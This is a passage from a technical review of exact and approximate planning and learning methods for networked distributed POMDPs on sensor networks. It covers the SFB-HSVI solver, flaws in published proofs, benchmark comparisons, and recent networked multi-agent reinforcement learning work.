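The theorem goes beyond Proposition 1 by showing that a planner can discard the joint distribution during search and update the marginals one at a time. If two beginnings produce the same marginals, they have the same best continuation, even if their full occupancy states differ.

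### The marginals of the sensor chain

Take the two-step chain again, with each target equally likely to be present or absent at the start. At the first step, sensors 1 and 2 scan target 1 while sensor 3 is off and learns nothing. The marginal for the link {1, 2} is then:

| Readings of sensors 1 and 2 | Target 1 present | Target 1 absent |
|---|---|---|
| Present, present | 0.4160 | 0.0035 |
| Present, absent | 0.1040 | 0.0315 |
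| Absent, present | 0.1040 | 0.0315 |
| Absent, absent | 0.0260 | 0.2835 |

The marginal for the link {2, 3} needs only sensor 2's reading:

| Reading of sensor 2 | Target 2 present | Target 2 absent |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.3191 | 0.2359 |
| Absent | 0.2559 | 0.1891 |

For brevity, each table leaves out the other target. The full marginals include both, because both belong to the unaffectable state.

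The second table and the policies of sensors 2 and 3 are enough to calculate the link value of 13.245 found earlier. Having sensor 1 off at the first step would change the first table but not the second.

The split saves no space on such a small problem. At the second step, the full occupancy state has 4 states × 8 joint histories = 32 entries, and the two marginals together also have 32. The split saves space with more steps and more agents. At the third step, a pair of sensors has 16 joint histories regardless of team size, while a team of fifteen has 4¹⁵, or about a billion.

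### One maximum for the whole team

The theorem concerns a fixed joint policy. The introduction to the 2014 paper describes the optimal value function itself as a sum of linear functions, but that is too strong. The optimal value is

V\*(η) = max over π of Σₗ Σ ηₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, hₗ) · Vₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, hₗ),

with a single maximum outside the sum, because links that share an agent cannot choose their policies separately. In the example with one step left, the optimum switches from one sum of link values to another as p varies. The planner needs less information to evaluate a plan, but it still has to coordinate the links to find one.

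### What the split changes in the solver

Dibangoye and colleagues call the version of FB-HSVI that uses the graph SFB-HSVI, where the S stands for "separable". It changes both costly operations.

SFB-HSVI tracks the team by updating each link's marginal separately, and it can reuse earlier results. For example, if two joint decision rules differ only in what sensor 9 does, the next marginal for the link {1, 2} is the same under both, so the solver computes it once.

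To choose a joint decision rule, the solver sets up a constraint optimization problem with one variable for each link and each combination of its members' histories. The variable's value is the joint action the members take after those histories. Constraints must prevent an agent from taking different actions on two links after the same history. For the row of ten sensors at the third step, this gives 9 × 16 = 144 variables with nine possible values each, instead of a million payoffs that each involve the whole team. A general-purpose solver, toulbar2, then finds the best combination of values. The problem can still be hard in the worst case, but it is sparse, which such solvers exploit.

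SFB-HSVI also uses different bounds from FB-HSVI. For its lower bound, it stores only the link values of the best joint policy found so far, while FB-HSVI keeps linear functions from many policies. Storing only these values takes far less memory, but the bound is often weaker at occupancy states that the best policy does not reach, which can slow the search.

The new upper bound interpolates separately for each link. FB-HSVI compares the current occupancy state with a stored one and uses a single weight for how much of the stored state the current one contains. SFB-HSVI calculates a weight for every marginal, so its upper bound is lower than FB-HSVI's or equal to it.

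The proof that this bound is never too low has a gap. It assumes that each link's share of a stored upper bound limits what that link can earn, but a stored point limits only the total over all links. Suppose one step is left, and sensor 2 can earn 40 with sensor 1 or 60 with sensor 3. The stored value is 60, with a share of 0 for the link {1, 2}. Now suppose the occupancy state is the same except that sensor 3's battery is empty. The marginal for {1, 2} has not changed, so its share is still 0. The link {2, 3} can no longer earn anything, so its share is also 0. The formula therefore gives an upper bound of 0, although sensors 1 and 2 can still earn 40.

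This example assumes that the shares come from one joint decision rule, as the paper's selection step suggests. A solver that worked this way could stop too early and report a suboptimal plan as optimal. Using the smallest weight for every link would restore the standard bound, which is valid.

The selection step has a less serious flaw. With several stored points, it should choose the rule whose lowest bound is highest, but the paper solves one problem per point and compares the winners. If the bounds for three rules at two points are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), the third rule is the right choice, but neither problem selects it. This can misdirect the search, though it does not by itself make an upper bound too low.

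### The tests of 2014

The tests used five versions of the sensor problem, with a limit of 1,000 seconds and 1 GB of memory. Each sensor had two observations and between two and four actions. The table gives running times in seconds, and a dash means that the solver ran out of time or memory:

| Network | Sensors | States | Solver | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
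| 5-P | 5 | 12 | With graph | 2.03 | 3.65 | 9.36 | 35.4 | 231.4 |
| | | | Without | 3.77 | 10.4 | 32.3 | 125 | – |
| 7-H | 7 | 12 | With graph | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 40.4 |
| | | | Without | 1.7 | 5.7 | 18.3 | 50.4 | 162.6 |
| 11-helix | 11 | 49 | With graph | 3.1 | 6.4 | 21.7 | 140.7 | – |
| | | | Without | – | – | – | – | – |
| 15-3D | 15 | 60 | With graph | 4.6 | 7.9 | 22.4 | 78.3 | 272.7 |
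| | | | Without | – | – | – | – | – |
| 15-Mod | 15 | 16 | With graph | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 26.6 | 103.8 |
| | | | Without | – | – | – | – | – |

SFB-HSVI also solved 7-H for eight steps in 261 seconds. The paper's text says that the standard solver ran out of time on 7-H at T = 7, but its table lists a time of 162.6 seconds for that case.

This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of how locality affects optimal planning, because both solvers search the same way and differ only in how they use the graph. On the two smaller networks, using the graph made little difference at T = 3 and about a fourfold difference at the longest horizons that both solvers finished. On the three larger networks, only the solver that used the graph could produce a plan. The experiment does not show how much each change to the solver contributed.

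Memory limits are a good explanation for the standard solver's failures. Before any merging, the occupancy state at the third step has about 200,000 entries (4⁷ × 12) for 7-H and about 205 million (4¹¹ × 49) for 11-helix. At eight bytes per entry, the 11-helix state would take 1.6 GB.

When the solver was given the graph, team size hardly affected its running time. At T = 7, it solved the fifteen-sensor network 15-Mod in less than half the time it took for the five-sensor 5-P. The horizon mattered much more. Each extra step multiplied the running time by 1.5 to 6.5, and it solved no network beyond eight steps.

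The number of states probably matters too. Every marginal includes the whole unaffectable state, which had at most 60 values in these benchmarks. If a row of fifteen sensors had a separate target on each of its 14 links, each either present or absent, the unaffectable state would have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 values. The solver would then also need a way to split up the targets.

### Against GOA and SPIDER

Dibangoye and colleagues report that GOA quickly ran out of memory even on the smallest benchmarks, so they give no times for it. This counts against their 2012 prediction that GOA would probably beat general solvers when interactions are mainly binary. The sensor problem fits that description, since tracking a target takes two sensors, yet a general solver without the graph handled both of the smaller networks, which GOA could not. GOA has to list whole policies, and at T = 7 even a sensor with two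 actions has about 1.7 × 10³⁸ of them.

The 2014 experiments did not include SPIDER. In 2007, SPIDER failed to solve the P network at T = 3 within 10,000 seconds, while in 2014 FB-HSVI needed less than 4 seconds without the graph and SFB-HSVI about 2. But Nair and colleagues gave every sensor in the P network four actions, and the 2014 version has two or three. Having three actions instead of four would cut SPIDER's unpruned work along a branch of four sensors by a factor of about 3,000, so the results don't show which planner is faster on that network for three steps. Longer horizons should favour FB-HSVI, because SPIDER searches over complete policies.

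### How far to trust the reported optima

The 2014 tests also included two approximate planners for ND-POMDPs, constraint-based dynamic programming (CBDP) and FANS. At T = 3, the values of the plans were:

| Network | CBDP | FANS | SFB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-P | 198.1 | 198.1 | 332.0 |
| 7-H | 255.5 | 175.8 | 418.0 |
| 11-helix | 328.8 | 255.0 | 554.4 |
| 15-3D | 529.0 | 514.2 | 814.0 |
| 15-Mod | 515.9 | 367.6 | 814.0 |

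The gap widened with the horizon. On 7-H at T = 7, SFB-HSVI's plan had a value of 1,082.8, compared with 507.5 for CBDP and 376.8 for FANS. But CBDP took only 8 seconds, and it could plan ten steps for 15-3D, which SFB-HSVI could not.

Dibangoye and colleagues take these gaps as evidence that exact solvers are necessary. The gaps are surprisingly large, since SPIDER's approximate versions lost less than 20 percent on similar networks. If much better plans exist, it is also odd that two unrelated planners found plans of exactly the same value on 5-P, at both T = 3 and T = 7. The two planners may share a weakness, or the programs may have used slightly different versions of the problem. Evaluating all the plans in one model would show which explanation is right.

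The flaw in the upper bound matters most for the larger networks. On 5-P and 7-H, the table gives one value for both solvers, so the standard solver's valid bound supports the claim of optimality for every horizon it finished. On the networks with eleven and fifteen sensors, that claim depends only on the new bound. The plans there may well be optimal, but the published proof does not guarantee that they are. The running times still show how far the method can scale.

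Later papers by members of the same group leave this question open, because neither the 2016 article nor the work of Peralez and colleagues includes these networks. The sequential method of Peralez and colleagues makes it easier to choose a rule, but its occupancy state still grows exponentially with the size of the team. Link marginals reduce this growth, so a solver could in principle benefit from combining them with the sequential method.

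## What approximate planning and learning show about larger networks

For the fifteen-sensor networks in the 2014 tests, the solver planned at most seven steps. Methods without a guarantee of an optimal policy have handled up to 25 sensors and 100 steps. Their results are good evidence that local interaction makes larger teams manageable, because these methods compute mostly one link at a time. The results are much weaker evidence about the quality of the policies. A policy's value is only a lower bound on the optimal value, so judging its quality requires knowing the optimal value or an upper bound on it.

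### Keeping each agent's policy small

Three approximate planners for ND-POMDPs search through much smaller sets of policies than GOA and SPIDER do.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Marecki, Gupta and colleagues, 2008) introduced FANS, which gives each agent a finite-state controller. The controller is a small set of nodes, each with an action and a rule for which node follows each observation. In the best plan for the two-step sensor chain, sensor 1 needs only one node because it always scans east. Sensor 2 needs two nodes. It scans west at the first node, stays there if it observes "present", and moves to the second node if it observes "absent". At the second node, it scans east.

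With three actions and two observations, an agent has 144 possible controllers with two nodes, whatever the horizon, but 19,683 with three. FANS therefore tries to add nodes only where they help:

1. It gives each agent a small controller.
2. It finds the best joint policy for controllers of these sizes, using SPIDER's tree of agents and upper bounds.
3. It selects some agents, adds a node to each of their controllers, and searches again.
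4. It stops when the extra nodes raise the team's value by less than a chosen amount.

Versions of FANS differ in how they select agents to receive nodes. "Equality" adds a node to every agent, "Greedy" starts with the agents that have the most neighbours, and "Node" favours agents that would gain most if they could see the full state.

Controllers also make a joint policy easier to evaluate. The planner needs one value for each combination of world state and controller nodes, instead of one for each combination of histories, so the table for a step does not grow with the horizon. On the chain of four sensors at T = 6, FANS took 0.73 seconds, while the local search LID-JESP took 309 seconds. The largest test of FANS had fifteen sensors and three steps.

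Constraint-based dynamic programming (CBDP), which Kumar and Zilberstein introduced in 2009, uses policy trees but stores only a few for each agent. It works backwards from the last step, sampling several beliefs about the state that the team might hold at each step. For each belief, it solves a constraint optimization problem on the interaction graph to choose every agent's next action and the stored tree to follow after each observation. It keeps the resulting trees and discards the rest, which may include parts of an optimal policy. An agent with three stored trees, three actions and two observations has only 3 × 3² = 27 candidate trees at each step, so the work grows linearly with the horizon.

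In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs*, Zhang and Lesser (2011) ran CBDP for ten steps on the fifteen-sensor network 15-3D, but it could not plan even two steps on a grid of 25 sensors. The grid's shape may be part of the reason. If every pair of adjacent sensors shares a reward term, the grid has an induced width of 5. With five actions and three stored trees, each sensor would have 45 candidates, and eliminating one sensor could require evaluating 45⁶, or about 8 billion, combinations.

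The third planner, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2011, uses controllers that may choose actions at random. It plans for an unlimited number of steps and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. The method turns planning into probabilistic inference. In its model, the process stops after a random number of steps T, with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, and a success signal then appears with a probability that rises linearly with the reward at that step. The overall probability of success rises linearly with the joint policy's value, so the policy most likely to succeed also has the highest value.

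To raise this probability, the planner uses expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for models with hidden variables. The contribution of each link f to an agent's update is a weight μ_f(a, q), which measures how strongly success is associated with action a in memory state q. The agent's new probability of choosing a in q is

π(a | q) = (1 / C) · Σ μ_f(a, q),

where the sum runs over the agent's links and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The planner can calculate the weights for different links in parallel.

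The largest test had twenty sensors and six targets. Each sensor had a battery with five levels, which gave the problem 2,700 × 5²⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁷, states. A single link involves only two batteries, so its calculation covers 2,700 × 5² = 67,500 states. With five memory states per sensor, each round took 171 seconds on eight processor cores, and the planner converged within 200 rounds. Snopt, a commercial nonlinear solver, could handle only the five-sensor network and ran out of memory on larger ones.

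### How close the plans come to the optimum

Marecki and colleagues could compare FANS with the optimum on only the two smallest networks, which SPIDER had solved. The values at T = 3 were:

| Network | SPIDER | Best version of FANS | Fastest version ("Node") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of four | 226.6 | 226.6 | 226.6 |
| Star of five | 114.4 | 114.4 | 90.1 |
| P of five | – | 143.9 | 143.9 |
| 7-H | – | 142.8 | 106.7 |
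| 11-helix | – | 113.3 | 32.2 |
| 15-3D | – | 332.4 | 278.2 |
| 15-Mod | – | 322.7 | 207.2 |

The loss from the "Node" version is up to 35 percent according to the paper's text, but about 72 percent on 11-helix according to its table. The 72 percent is measured against another version of FANS, not the optimum. The speed of the fastest version is therefore weak evidence that good policies for large networks can be found with little computation.

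For the P network, FANS came within 5 percent of an upper bound computed by SPIDER, so the optimum in that version of the problem was at most about 151. In the 2014 tests, the optimal value for a network of the same name was 332.0, and FANS scored 198.1, also above that bound. The two papers must have used different rewards, probabilities or starting conditions. This makes it more plausible that mismatched versions explain some of the large gaps between exact and approximate planners in 2014. Kumar and colleagues also changed these networks by adding batteries, and Zhang and Lesser changed the starting beliefs, so a shared network name does not make values from different papers comparable.

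The inference-based planner has an upper bound for every network in its tests:

| Network | Targets | Value of the plan | Upper bound | Share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-P | 2 | 1,250.89 | 2,820 | 44% |
| 11-helix | 3 | 1,509.27 | 4,230 | 36% |
| 15-3D | 5 | 3,094.05 | 7,050 | 44% |
| 20D | 6 | 4,154.04 | 8,460 | 49% |

The bound assumes that the team detects every target at every step and loses reward only for recharging. It is exactly 1,410 per target in all four networks, so it does not depend on the sensors' layout or the noise in their readings. The plan for twenty sensors could be close to optimal, or a plan worth nearly twice as much could exist.

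Kumar and colleagues compared their planner with controllers they had designed by hand on 11-helix. With a reward of 1 per detection and no penalties, the planner reached 15.7 and the hand-made controllers 13.92. When recharging was penalised, the values were 5.27 and −3.36, because the hand-made controllers did not save power. These results show that the planner found useful behaviour, but not that its plans were near the optimum, since the hand-made controllers were simple.

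The inference method can also get stuck well below a known better policy. In their 2015 article, Kumar and colleagues report a value of −19 on a two-agent tiger problem for which Snopt found a policy with a value of about −3. The corresponding probabilities of success were 0.813 and 0.827, so a difference of only 0.014 in probability corresponded to about 16 points of reward. They acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find an optimal policy. There is also some doubt about how typical the results for sensor networks are, because the 2011 paper describes them as the best of ten runs, while the 2015 article gives the same figures as averages of ten.

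### Learning with communication

All these planners need the model's probabilities in advance. Zhang and Lesser instead used reinforcement learning, in which agents improve their policies from the rewards they receive. Their agents learn in a simulator and communicate both while learning and while carrying out the policies.

One member of each link acts as its delegate and collects the members' observations. It keeps an estimate Qₗ(hₗ, aₗ) of the reward that the link will earn from now on if its members, after joint history hₗ, take joint action aₗ. After each step, the delegate updates this estimate:

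Qₗ(hₗ, aₗ) ← (1 − α) · Qₗ(hₗ, aₗ) + α · [ rₗ + Qₗ(h′ₗ, a\*ₗ) ].

Here rₗ is the link's latest reward, h′ₗ is its new history, and α is a small learning rate. The action a\*ₗ is the link's part of the joint action that maximizes the sum of the estimates over all links. Finding that joint action is a constraint optimization problem with one action per agent. The agents solve it with max-sum, an algorithm in which agents and delegates exchange messages. Max-sum is exact on graphs without cycles and approximate on others.

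Coordination matters even when no part of the state is hidden. In a chain of four sensors, suppose the three locations always have targets, worth 50, 60 and 50. Sensors that learn independently settle on the middle target, for a total of 60. The best plan is to split into two pairs and track the outer targets, for a total of 100.

Zhang and Lesser state that their method learns a globally optimal policy if the problem has groupwise observability, meaning that the observations on each link always determine the unaffectable state. Their proof has a gap because it treats a link's future reward as independent of the agents outside the link, but a communicating team chooses its actions using everyone's information.

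Suppose that both targets in a chain of three sensors are always present, and that sensor 2 can earn 40 with sensor 1 or 60 with sensor 3. With one step left, the team's best total is 60 if sensor 3's battery is charged, 40 if only sensor 1's is, and 0 if both are empty. No sum of one term for the link {1, 2} and another for {2, 3} gives the right total in every case, because terms that fit the cases with at most one of these batteries charged would give 100 when both are charged, and the correct total is 60. The proof does work if the agents have no local states, but then their actions cannot affect later steps, and the team only has to find the best joint action for the present step.

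The theorem does not cover the sensor networks in the experiments, because they do not have groupwise observability. On 15-3D with ten steps, the coordinated learners outperformed CBDP after about one hundredth of CBDP's computing time. On the grid of 25 sensors, they learned policies for up to 100 steps and earned almost twice as much as independent learners. These are the largest tests of any ND-POMDP method described here, and they show that a team can learn one link at a time on a network too large for CBDP.

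The comparison with CBDP does not show which method finds better policies, because CBDP's agents cannot communicate. On the two-step sensor chain, sharing readings after the first step can raise the team's expected reward from 97.47 to 106.64, so a learner that communicates could beat an optimal planner that does not. Zhang and Lesser call a direct comparison inappropriate. They also describe CBDP's policies as nearly optimal, but give no upper bound to support this.

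Communication also changes how much locality helps. *Introducing Communication in Dis-POMDPs with Locality of Interaction* (Tasaki, Yabu and colleagues, 2010) lets agents share their full histories every k steps. With two possible observations, a six-step policy tree has 63 nodes, but if the agents synchronize after three steps, each stage needs only trees with 7 nodes. The agents need a separate tree for each belief they might hold after sharing, so the planner uses a limited set of representative beliefs. When the agents communicated often, the planner could make much longer plans. But with communication, an agent's best response depends on the whole team, not just its neighbours, and the version based on SPIDER is no longer optimal.

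### Learning when influence fades with distance

Recent work on learning in large networks mostly allows agents to affect their neighbours' states. It avoids the growing groups of the firefighting problem by assuming that an agent's influence weakens with distance. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) credits the first proofs of this kind to Qu, Lin and their colleagues, in papers from 2019 to 2021. The paper adds a test of how fast influence fades under a particular policy.

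Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, study teams in which each agent sees its own local state and earns a reward that depends only on that state and its own action. Its next state depends on its action, its own state and its neighbours' states. They assume that agents more than k links away can change an agent's expected future reward by at most

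c · ρ^(k+1), with ρ < 1.

If c = 2 and ρ = 0.5, agents more than three links away can change it by at most 0.125, and those more than six links away by at most about 0.016. An agent can therefore learn from a limited neighbourhood with a small error.

A sufficient condition is that the combined influence on an agent's next state from its own state, its action and its neighbours' states is at most ρ. This is quite restrictive. For example, a battery that reliably holds its charge fails the condition, because its present level fully determines the next one.

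Even when influence fades, Zhang and colleagues guarantee only that learning approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the policies improves the average reward to first order. In the first of their two examples of a poor stationary point, two agents earn 2 if both choose action a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Once both choose b, neither gains by switching alone, which is the same trap as in the sensor chain.

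In the second example, an agent controls a hidden switch with two good positions, left and right, and a bad one in the middle. Choosing "left" moves the switch one position to the left, or leaves it in place if it is already there. Choosing "right" does the reverse. An agent that picks each action half the time keeps the switch in a good position 2/3 of the time, and a slight change in its probabilities has no first-order effect on that share. But choosing "left" only a quarter of the time raises the share to 10/13, and always choosing the same action raises it to 1. The even split is the worst policy, so random variation during learning would probably move the agent away from it, while the trap in the first example is harder to escape.

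Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that also receive a large enough bonus for acting randomly. Under further conditions, learning approaches the global optimum of reward plus bonus, up to the errors from limited neighbourhoods and approximate value estimates. But the best policy with the bonus may earn less reward than the best policy without it.

They tested the method without the bonus on networks of up to 64 machines that need maintenance. When the machines formed a line and each value estimate used 16 features, agents that looked one link away earned 0.676 per step, while those that looked three links away earned 0.392, because the small estimate could not represent so much information. With 32 features, the difference disappeared. These tests show that the learner can run on large networks, but they compare only versions of that learner, so they do not show how close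 its policies are to the optimum.

*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Syed and Bai, 2025) instead works out exactly whose information matters to each agent. It uses three graphs, which show whose states and actions affect an agent's next state, whose states it observes, and who affects its reward. From these, Syed and Bai find the set of agents on which its expected future reward depends. If agents neither affect nor observe one another's states, this set contains only the agents in the reward term, as in an ND-POMDP. With more connections, the set can grow to include most of the team, in which case they include only agents within a limited distance. They prove that using the exact set reduces the variance of the learning signal compared with using information from the whole team, but they do not prove that learning converges.

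"Partial observability" has a narrower meaning in both papers than in an ND-POMDP. An agent may not see distant agents' states, but it sees its own exactly, so the team's combined observations reveal the full state, as in a Dec-MDP. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Ren and Dai, 2026) similarly lets each agent observe a fixed neighbourhood. Results for such teams do not directly apply to sensors that track a hidden target through noisy readings.

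### A different model with the same name

Some recent papers use "ND-POMDP" for a model whose network consists of communication links. *IMAGINE* (Leite, Conceição and Grilo, 2026) trains teams of up to three simulated drones to explore unknown buildings. It defines an ND-POMDP as a Dec-POMDP with a graph that shows which agents can communicate at each step. Transitions can depend on every agent's actions, and the whole team shares one reward for newly explored area. Drones within range exchange sensor data and maps, so one drone's movements can change what another learns.

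This definition does not require independent transitions and observations, or a reward that splits into local terms. The value of a joint policy therefore may not split along the communication links, so GOA and SPIDER cannot use those links as an interaction graph. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) uses a similar name, "networked dynamic partially observable Markov game" (ND-POMG), for another model with a changing communication network. Its agents exchange information only during training, then act separately.
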